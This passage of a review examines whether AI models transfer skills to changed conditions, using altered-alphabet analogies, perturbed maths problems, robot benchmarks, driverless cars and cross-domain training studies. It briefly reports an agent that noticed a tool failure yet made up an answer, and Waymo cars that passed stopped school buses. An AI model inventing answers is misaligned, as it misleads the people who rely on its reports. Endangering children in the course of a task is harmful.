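But the ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, and GPT-3 might have relied on that. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) proposed a general check called a counterfactual task, which keeps the reasoning procedure but changes the usual conditions. Performance should drop if the skill is tied to those conditions rather than general. On most of the tasks, GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance but worse than under the usual conditions.

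In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) applied this check to letter strings and also gave the altered puzzles to people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, making seven alphabets for each number, and made two more alphabets out of symbols. They had 136 people each solve 14 puzzles, without the complications. Over all the alphabets, people answered 75.3% correctly, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again with symbols.

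Lewis and Mitchell's human participants also beat GPT-3 on the ordinary alphabet, unlike Webb and colleagues' students. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the participants or procedures may have differed between the two studies. That is a reason to put more weight on how each group's scores changed across alphabets than on which group scored higher.

A larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), found little skill to transfer on the hardest puzzles, where both people and GPT-4 did poorly on every alphabet. Adding a single complication lowered people's accuracy to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%. The study also found poor transfer on a different task, in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0%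 to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either, so unfamiliar symbols don't always lower accuracy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered-alphabet puzzles test counting as well as analogy. Language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and it correctly stated how far apart two letters were in the invented alphabet only 10.8% of the time. It solved more puzzles when allowed to write out intermediate steps, but still fewer than people did. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached people's level, but solved only 22.5% when told not to use code.

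Without being told to, the model wrote code to convert letters to positions. It used the code only for that and still had to find the rule. In the preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report 50 errors on 120 puzzles, an accuracy of 58%. Ten of the puzzles extended a sequence by a letter two places on. In nine of these, the model didn't check the gap with code, and it got all nine wrong by mistaking a step of two for a step of one. The team also repeated the test with a new alphabet, in case the model had seen the published puzzles, and the results barely changed.

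The reply shows that finding positions was a large part of GPT-4's trouble. This is compatible with a check that Lewis and Mitchell ran, in which GPT-4 could name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet at least 93% of the time. The check stated the relation and asked for the letter, whereas a puzzle, like the question about distances, requires the solver to work out the relation from the letters. GPT-4 could apply "next" when told to, but it often failed to recognise it. An ambulance program with the same weakness could follow the rule "send the nearest qualified crew" without being able to infer it from a log of past jobs.

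Counting doesn't obviously explain the grids with a moved gap, and it doesn't fully explain a later experiment with easier puzzles. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four language models on five short puzzles. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table gives the percentage correct.

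| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on familiar letters and clearly worse on symbols. In a separate task, Claude 3.5 could name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another about equally well in all three lists, but its score on the analogies fell. Some of the models' wrong answers, such as i j k e, copied a letter from the example instead of the relation, a mistake people never made.

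The models had an extra worked example and could see their earlier answers, which should have helped them. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, which left no room to write out any working or run code. The experiment therefore measured how well the models could answer immediately, without the aids that had helped GPT-4.

The models also had more trouble with "previous" than with "next". Stevenson and colleagues connect this with language models being trained to predict what comes next. The same difficulty appears in small models even with the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model that had seen two examples of the "previous" rule got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last, unchanged letter correctly. Opiełka, Rosenbusch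 and Stevenson, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that a 70-billion-weight Llama model lost accuracy steadily as the alphabet moved further from the memorised one, which would matter less if the model had a general idea of "next".

None of these experiments with altered alphabets included a reasoning model, which is trained to write long intermediate working before it answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on text versions of puzzles like Raven's. Its accuracy was 86.6% on the standard set and 17.0% on a harder one, close to the score expected from guessing, although it produced 3.4 times as much working on the harder set. We can't attribute the drop to a failure of analogy alone, because the harder set combined longer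 rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what each picture contained.

The evidence is also getting old. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still takes its letter-string results for language models from Lewis and Mitchell's tests of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Those results are solid for models that answer immediately, but they are a weak guide to a 2026 model that reasons at length and runs code, because both abilities helped GPT-4 on the same puzzles.

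### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

In math word problems, too, the surface can change while the structure stays the same. Sharing 35 pencils among seven children is no harder than sharing 24 apples among six. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this to build *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, turned them into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions from each template.

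Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. This suggests that some models had memorised part of the test. But the losses varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost only 0.3 percentage points, so even in 2024 a strong model could apply the method to new numbers nearly every time.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of the last day's kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. Accuracy on problems of this kind fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns and don't really reason. However, the test had no human comparison group, and some people would probably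 subtract the five kiwis too, since nearly every number in a school exercise matters.

A harder test keeps a problem's wording almost the same but changes the method needed to solve it. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still worked after a simple edit but failed after a hard one. On the hard edits, o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder in themselves. But Huang and colleagues also found models making the opposite mistake from missing an analogy, applying the old method without noticing that it no longer suited the problem.

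*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a related tendency in two small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outcomes: they tended to answer from well-known facts even when a problem told them to assume something contradictory. On such problems, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Together, these tests show that changing names and numbers was already a minor problem for the best models of 2024, though GSM-Symbolic had seemed to show otherwise. Those models, and the early reasoning models after them, had more trouble deciding whether a familiar-looking problem still called for the familiar method. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores shouldn't be read as a measure of systems released in 2026.

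### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can be very good at prediction and still not have learned the relation that would carry over to a new task. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. From this one can calculate a planet's orbit, and also many other things, such as the pull on a spacecraft. But one can also predict orbits by learning the shapes that planets trace, as Kepler did before Newton. Accurate predictions of orbits don't show which of the two a system has learned.

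In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish them. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of data) to predict the force acting on a planet. A model that already used something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the law gives that force.

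The transformer predicted forces poorly. When the team searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they got complicated expressions that looked nothing like Newton's law. The expressions also differed between samples of solar systems, so the transformer had not learned a single consistent law, even a wrong one. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but failed when the question changed.

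The transformer was small by current standards, and its training data contained only orbits. A rule that works only for orbits is never wrong on such data, so nothing in training favored a deeper one. Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models examples of forces and asked for more. These models did not recover Newton's law either, although their training text must have stated it many times. They failed to apply known physics unprompted, but they might still succeed if asked to use Newton's law, which is a much easier task.

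### Robots with moved objects and in new homes

Robots have to handle changes that text models never face, such as a cup placed ten centimetres further left, dimmer light or a nudged camera. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the best models complete more than 90% of them. But the usual test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

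Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings in *LIBERO-PRO*. Under some of these changes, models that had scored above 90% completed none of the tasks. The models had in effect memorised a movement for each scene. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the team replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and some did the same when the instruction was gibberish.

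*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one factor at a time, including the layout, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes in viewpoint or starting pose. Rewording the instruction did much less harm, but the team found that the models largely ignored the instruction, so their stable scores don't show that they understood the new wording.

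These failures are clear, and the researchers who reported them were not selling robots. But the models they tested had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated scenes. The company Physical Intelligence used a broader mix of data to train π0.5, a model it presented in April 2025. It combined about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework with a much larger amount from other robots, images and text on the web, and spoken instructions. It then tested robots in homes that were not in the training data by having them tidy kitchens and bedrooms.

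The robots often managed to put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket, but they also made many mistakes. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance in new homes improved as that number rose, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of a model whose training had included the test homes. This is the best evidence here of successful transfer to new places, but it comes from trials in a small number of homes, which the company ran and scored itself.

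It also fits the LIBERO failures better than it might seem to. A model that has seen one kitchen can succeed by memorising where the sink is. With a hundred kitchens in the data, memorising positions stops working and looking for the sink works better. By then, however, a new kitchen is much less novel. The robots met familiar kinds of furniture and chores in a new arrangement, which is closer to level one than to the step from ambulances to repair crews.

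### Driverless cars in new cities

Driving in a second city also falls between the first two levels. Most of what matters stays the same, including how cars move and how pedestrians behave at a crossing. But street layouts, signs and local habits differ, and in some countries people drive on the other side of the road.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, prepares for a new city by having people drive its cars around it and build a detailed map that includes kerbs, lane markings and stop signs. Employees then supervise test drives before the company removes the human driver. In Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the left, it began in 2025 with professional drivers at the wheel. Waymo says its core driving software carries over from city to city with limited adjustment. Its expansion from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta makes that plausible, but outsiders can't see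 how much retraining each move took. People do part of the adapting when they make the map, as the engineers did when they retrained the ambulance program.

A comparison by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Most of those miles were driven in Phoenix and San Francisco, so the comparison provides very little evidence of how well the software transfers to a new place in its first months there.

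A less favourable case is Waymo's service in Austin, which opened in March 2025. That autumn the city's school district reported that Waymo's cars had passed school buses that had stopped for children about 20 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and in December the company issued a recall in the form of another software update. Drivers in Phoenix must stop for school buses too, so the move to Austin may not have caused the problem. But the case shows that a driving system can have a flaw when it enters a new city that its earlier record had not revealed.

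Wayve, a British company, relies less on detailed maps and more on a single network that learns to drive from data. In 2025 it reported that its system, developed mainly in Britain, performed as well in the United States as in Britain after about 500 additional hours of American driving data. If so, most of the skill carried over, including to the other side of the road, since 500 hours is a small amount for learning to drive from scratch. However, Wayve used its own measure of performance and had a safety driver in the car. Confirming the result would require an independent test of how often that driver needed to take over in each country.

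## Does training on one class of problem help with others?

The tests with altered alphabets, new kitchens and new cities mostly examined finished systems. They show how well a system copes with a new setting, but not how much any particular part of its training contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers train a model on some classes of problem and compare its results on other classes before and after the training.

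### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise such an experiment:

transfer ratio = gain on the held-out class / gain on the trained class

Each gain is the score after training minus the score before it, in percentage points. Suppose a language model solves 30% of dispatch problems and 40% of timetabling problems. Engineers train it only on dispatch, and its scores rise to 80% and 50%. The ratio of the timetabling gain to the dispatch gain is (50 − 40) / (80 − 30) = 0.2, so timetabling gained a fifth as much as dispatch. A ratio of 0 would mean that the training did not change the timetabling score. If that score had fallen to 30%, the ratio would be −0.2. This is negative transfer, in which training on one class of problem makes the model worse at another.

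The ratio can mislead because it becomes very large when the gain on the trained class is tiny, and because it depends on how much room each test leaves for improvement. It also doesn't separate better problem solving from better-presented answers. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may lose marks because it rambles or never states a final answer, and almost any training that fixes this will raise its scores on many tests.

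### Ten planning domains and two new ones

Planning is a good place to look for transfer, because the same method works in very different domains. Researchers write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL. A domain file lists the possible actions, along with each action's requirements and effects. Moving a truck, for example, requires the truck to be at one depot and puts it at another. A problem file gives the starting situation and the goal, and the planner has to find a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.

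Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a small model with 1.7 billion weights on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains. They tested it on 1,000 new problems from those domains and 500 from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. A checking program called VAL accepted a plan only if every action was permitted when it came up and the plan reached the goal.

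After three passes through the training data, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid in the ten familiar domains and 0% in the two new ones. Results in the familiar domains ranged from 16% in one about satellites to 100% in two others. In the new domains, the model wrote correct PDDL and rarely attempted a forbidden action, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could use unfamiliar actions legally, but it couldn't choose among them to reach an unfamiliar goal. The validity score doesn't show this limited transfer because it gives no credit for partly correct plans.

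Belcamino and colleagues don't report how the model did before training, so we know only that the transfer ratio is zero or below. It is probably close to zero, because the untrained model produced too few successful plans for the team to start reinforcement learning from it, so training could not have lowered its score much. A general method could solve the problems. Probe, an ordinary planning program, supplied the solutions by reading each domain's rules and searching for a plan, and the language model had the same rules in its input.

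To see what the model had learned instead, the team changed how the problems looked but kept their structure. In one version, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with arbitrary codes such as a_0 and o_7. The codes were consistent within a problem but changed from one problem to the next, so the model could not learn that "drive", or any particular code, meant movement. Trained and tested this way, it produced valid plans 71.4% of the time. In most domains, therefore, it could still plan when only the structure was familiar. But in a domain about maintenance, its score fell from 98% to 0%. The model must have relied on the names there, either for their meaning or because they were the same in every problem. The test removed both kinds of help together, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

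Another version kept the names but left the step numbers and brackets out of the plans. The average fell to 72.2%, and the score for stacking blocks fell from 90% to 4%, even though the actions were the same.

Fine-tuning on Probe's solutions rewards the model for copying one particular plan, even where others would work. Belcamino and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning with rewards based on VAL's checks, which they call verifier-reward training. They started with a model that had been trained for one pass on the shortened plans and scored 51.9%. The model wrote several plans for each problem. A valid plan received 1 point, a well-formed plan that missed the goal 0.1, a plan with a forbidden action −0.1, and anything else 0. Half a pass of this training raised the score to 80.1%, compared with 75.2% after two full passes of copying, though each verifier-reward pass took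 about five times as long as a copying pass. The score in Rover and Briefcase was still 0%.

Rewarding any plan that worked was not enough to produce a general planner. But this was one run of one small model, tested on only two new domains. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten training domains may be too few, so more varied training is an obvious thing to try.

### What mathematics training does to other skills

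A larger model did carry over some of its gains from one subject to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a base model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In fine-tuning by example, it learned to reproduce worked solutions from an even larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

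| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned by example | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Other reasoning covered science, medicine, coding and planning. The last column covered tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. (For the model trained by reinforcement learning, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0 on other reasoning, but their four scores average 51.0.)

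The transfer ratio from mathematics to other reasoning tasks is 0.69 for fine-tuning by example and 0.80 for reinforcement learning. The ratios for the remaining tasks are −1.11 and 0.29, respectively, so fine-tuning by example lowered the model's performance on these tasks by slightly more than it improved performance in mathematics.

The high ratios for other reasoning come mainly from one test, the planning questions, on which the untrained model scored 10.7% and the two trained models scored 68.6% and 65.4%. So large a gain from training on mathematics alone suggests that the untrained model had trouble giving answers in the right form. Without the planning questions, the ratios fall to about 0.04 for fine-tuning by example and 0.36 for reinforcement learning. This means reinforcement learning improved scores on the remaining tests about a third as much as in mathematics, while fine-tuning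 by example improved them by almost nothing.

Huan and colleagues use a related measure, the Transferability Index, which divides relative gains instead of percentage-point gains. A version of their model fine-tuned on solutions written without extended reasoning has an index of 741.5% for other reasoning. This figure exaggerates the transfer because the model had improved by less than five points in mathematics, which made the divisor very small.

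The team also compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models from other developers. Those trained by reinforcement learning were consistently better at keeping or improving their other skills than those fine-tuned by example. The models differed in many ways besides the training method, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence that the training method caused the difference.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less, because the model learns from its own answers and not from another model's text. The word probabilities of the model trained this way did change much less than those of the fine-tuned model. But a measure of how far the models' internal features moved fits this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning by example, far too similar to explain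 their respective scores of 53.2 and 21.1.

### Checkable answers and open-ended conversation

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether advice is good. For tasks like advice, developers use a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score each reply. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on program-checked answers with training on a reward model's scores, in both directions. Each time, they started from a base model with 4 billion weights and used 5,000 prompts and the same learning method.

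| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests coding. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's.

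The transfer ratio works badly here because the conversation test left more room for improvement than the mathematics test. Mathematics training added 8.2 points on MATH500 and 25.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a ratio of about 3, but this doesn't mean that it helped conversation three times as much as mathematics. It makes more sense to compare each gain with the gain from training directly on the skill being tested. Training on conversation produced 93% of the gain from direct training on MATH500 and 61% on the harder AIME. Training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain from direct training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Conversation training therefore helped mathematics more than mathematics training helped conversation.

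The conversation training differed from the mathematics training in both its prompts and its reward, so the team also varied each separately. Training with the reward model on mathematics prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9 to 34.3. With the same reward model, the score reached 47.8 after training on a broader set of questions from the web, and 54.0 when half the training prompts were conversations. High conversation scores required both the reward model and open-ended prompts, while mathematics and coding improved by similar amounts under every combination. A second judge gave lower scores for conversation but ranked the models in the same order, and the pattern held in a model with 8 billion weights.

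Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. Its AIME score nearly doubled, but its MATH500 score fell to 65.8, and its score on a science test fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing on the science test, which has four options per question, would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. A fall in a score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge.

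### Changing an agent's tools, feedback and domain

Agents are models that work through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results, so their situation can change in more ways than that of a model answering a single question. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning (RL) had an advantage over fine-tuning by example, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they did not test tool use. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning also had an advantage there. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, such as one that finds the name belonging to a telephone number.

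Lv and colleagues changed the users' queries, the tools, the observations that tools return, or the whole domain. They sorted the tests into four tiers by the ability each requires: perception (understanding requests and tool descriptions), interaction (responding to feedback), reasoning (combining tools), and internalization (generalizing what was learned). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests, averaged where the team tested several tools separately.

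| Tier | Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned by example | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Query buried in irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Tool names replaced by random codes | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | Familiar tool name, but the description forbids its old use | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
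| Interaction | Tool fails and names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | Tool uses a different price discount | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | Order in which tools depend on each other reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | Places become medical facilities | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Changes to the format of tool calls and results made little difference to either trained model. The model trained with reinforcement learning handled most of the other changes better than the fine-tuned model, especially when an error message named the tool to use instead. In those cases, the fine-tuned model often carried on as if the original call had worked. But the fine-tuned model did better when irrelevant text surrounded the query.

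In one example of a changed discount, a tool returned a discounted ticket price of 18.8, and its description said this was 0.1 times the original. The fine-tuned model noted the new factor and wrote the correct division, 18.8 / 0.1, but answered 94 instead of 188. A factor of 0.2, which one of the tools had used in training, would have given 94.

When the domain changed, the transfer ratio was 0.61 for fine-tuning by example and 0.98, which is nearly perfect transfer, for reinforcement learning. But the task was an easy one of its kind, because each map tool had exactly one medical counterpart that worked in the same way. The model didn't have to find out where the analogy failed, whereas an ambulance program applied to repair crews would.

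Reversing the dependencies kept the subject but changed the structure. For example, a tool that found a name from a telephone number was replaced by one that found the number from the name. The tool descriptions gave the new order, but both models often followed the old one. The ratios were 0.37 and 0.38, so a new structure in a familiar domain was harder than a familiar structure in a new domain. Partway through its training, the fine-tuned model showed negative transfer on this test, getting 13.4% right after 400 steps, compared with 20.2% before any training.

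Another test made questions unanswerable by disabling a tool that had no substitute. The untrained model identified 12.2% of these cases as unanswerable, but the fine-tuned model identified only 0.2%. The model trained by reinforcement learning often mentioned the error but still made up an answer. All the problems in its training had been solvable, and it got no reward for declining to answer.

Lv and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a commercial route-finding service instead of one simulated tool, and saw the same trends. The tasks were still short and narrow, and nearly all the training was on one kind of question.

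### From office work to software engineering

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested a wider transfer with a much larger model. It has 122 billion weights but uses about 10 billion at a time. They trained it on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing, but no software engineering. A typical task took 30 to 40 tool calls. The model learned first from 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then through reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

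| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the trained kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | – |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 0.55 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 0.16 |

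All five outside scores rose. The ratios are very rough because they rely on only 40 new tasks of the trained kind, where the rise from 10.0% to 27.5% represents seven more tasks. The highest ratio is the least surprising, since the training environment reused some of Toolathlon's tools. The two software tests are better evidence of transfer between different kinds of work. These results come from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, a company that supplies training data.

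Mehta and colleagues also found that the model behaved differently after training. On 731 software tasks, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It also reread less information and made much shorter changes to the code. In office tasks, too, it checked its work against the original request more often. In one library task, the untrained model listed 44 books, read the same list back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

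Habits like these could plausibly help with both office work and software. But they may have come from Kimi K2.6's examples, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two stages of training. The reward also included some credit for using several tools and finishing normally, even when the work was poor, so part of the improvement may be a greater tendency to attempt and complete tasks.

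A second training pass over the same tasks brought no improvement, and performance fell further in a third. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or learning the particular tasks too closely.

### Whether training adds a skill or draws one out

The table sets the five experiments side by side. Its last column is a judgement based on what each model could do before training.

| Study | Weights | Distance from training to test | Transfer | New skill or existing one? |
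|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belcamino and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Same notation and method, new domains | None in valid plans | Probably new |
| Yin and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Between mathematics, code and conversation | Strong, but asymmetric | Mostly existing |
| Lv and colleagues | 7 billion | New domain, same structure | Strong with reinforcement learning | Partly existing |
| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion | Mathematics to other tasks | Moderate with reinforcement learning, negative for some tasks with fine-tuning by example | Probably existing |
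| Mehta and colleagues | 122 billion | Office work to software | Modest | Unclear |

The smallest model is the only one that failed completely, but size doesn't explain the other results. The 7-billion-weight model carried over nearly all of its gain in an easy change of domain, while the 122-billion-weight model carried over about half at most. Similarity between the problems doesn't explain the results either. Rover and Briefcase have far more in common with the other planning domains than a chat about holiday plans has with a competition mathematics problem, yet the planning skill didn't transfer and the chat training improved performance in mathematics.

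The results better fit the idea that training helps with other problems when the model already has the skills they require. A few thousand conversations can't teach much mathematics, so the chat training must largely have drawn out what the base model had learned from its original text. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half of the gain from 5,000. In the 8-billion-weight model, mathematics training raised the HumanEval score from 32.9% to 87.2%, though the prompts contained almost no programming. The planning model, by contrast, had to learn to produce valid plans almost from scratch, and what it learned didn't transfer to other domains.

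Yin and colleagues classified the errors on MATH500 and found that training improved reasoning as well as formatting. Errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had lowered the base model's score by only 1.8 points. The researchers also gave each model up to 32 attempts at every AIME problem. If training had only made the base model's occasional right answers more frequent, the base model should gradually catch up as the number of attempts grows. The trained models were still ahead at 32 attempts, so they may have gained some new ability, although more attempts might have closed the gap.

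This explanation remains a conjecture, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Testing it would require training the same model on a skill it already has and on one it lacks, with held-out tests equally different from the training problems in both cases. Other explanations are also possible, such as models learning shortcuts that work only in the training domains.

All five experiments relied mainly on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so some of the results may depend on how Alibaba trains its models. None of the experiments trained a frontier model. Even with open weights, researchers can only be sure that "held-out" problems were absent from the last stage of training. Mehta and colleagues state that they can't inspect the text their model originally learned from, so they don't claim that the test material was new to it. Outsiders can't inspect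 a frontier model's training data or rerun its training with one class of problem removed. A developer could do both, but others could calculate a transfer ratio only if the developer published the scores on that class before and after training.

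## Can AI systems work out an entirely unfamiliar situation?

The models in those training experiments always had a stated goal, such as producing a valid plan or a correct answer. At level three, nobody states the goal or explains the rules. Some researchers have studied such situations by changing without warning the rules of a game that a system already plays well. Others have put a system into a game it has never seen and given it no instructions.

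### Changing the rules in mid-game

Between 2019 and 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to study open-world novelty, meaning sudden, unannounced changes that the training data didn't cover and the system's designers didn't anticipate. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes its trials. An agent plays a long series of games of a kind it has trained on, such as Monopoly or Angry Birds. At some point, the evaluators change the game without telling the agent. A baseline agent, which is good at the ordinary game but has no means of handling novelty, plays the same series. Its results show how much the change hurts a system that doesn't adapt.

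The programme sorted the changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. The board might gain extra columns, the rooks and bishops might swap starting places, or captured pieces might come back after a delay. In another variation, a player wins by capturing one piece of each type. That change comes closest to level three, because an agent that still tries to checkmate the king has the wrong goal.

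Ten teams designed agents while six other teams handled the evaluations, and DARPA kept the two groups apart. The changes were therefore new to both the developers and their systems, as Chollet requires of a fair test.

To measure detection, the evaluators counted how often an agent reported a change only after it had happened, how many games it needed to notice, and how often it raised a false alarm. For recovery they used two ratios:

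reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before the change

task improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 40% after it. The agent being tested wins 50% of the first tenth of the changed games and 72% of the last tenth. Its initial reaction performance is 50 / 80, or about 0.63. Its task improvement rises from 50 / (50 + 40), or about 0.56, to 72 / (72 + 40), or about 0.64. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the agent did as well as the baseline.

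Only the rise is evidence of adaptation, since an agent that played better from the start would also do well on both ratios. Holder and colleagues also report that some agents kept up their scores because their method never depended on the details that changed, so they were robust and didn't need to adapt.

In the programme's results, an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it had detected the change, and identifying the type of change did not help much. These findings cast some doubt on the idea that a system must recognise a change before it can respond to it. The teams also found no clear way to predict how hard a change would be.

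Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, had tried to estimate this difficulty by comparing the winning moves before and after a change. They used Science Birds, a copy of Angry Birds, in which a solution is a series of shots that destroys all the pigs. For solutions of the same length, their measure is in outline

distance = (old solutions − new solutions + total shift) / the larger number of solutions

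A solution's shift is how far it lies from the nearest solution in the other version, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a level has 100 winning shots before a change and 60 afterwards, and the matched shots are 0.1 apart on average, the distance is (100 − 60 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.46. The distance can be negative if the change makes more shots work.

The team used 50 random players to find solutions under 12 changes and labelled each change easy, medium or hard by its distance. Agents built to handle novelty then passed 39.5% of levels after easy changes, 38.7% after medium ones and 22.1% after hard ones. The measure separated hard changes from the rest but barely separated medium from easy. It was less reliable for single changes, as one "easy" change lowered the pass rate by 13 points, the same as one of the hard ones.

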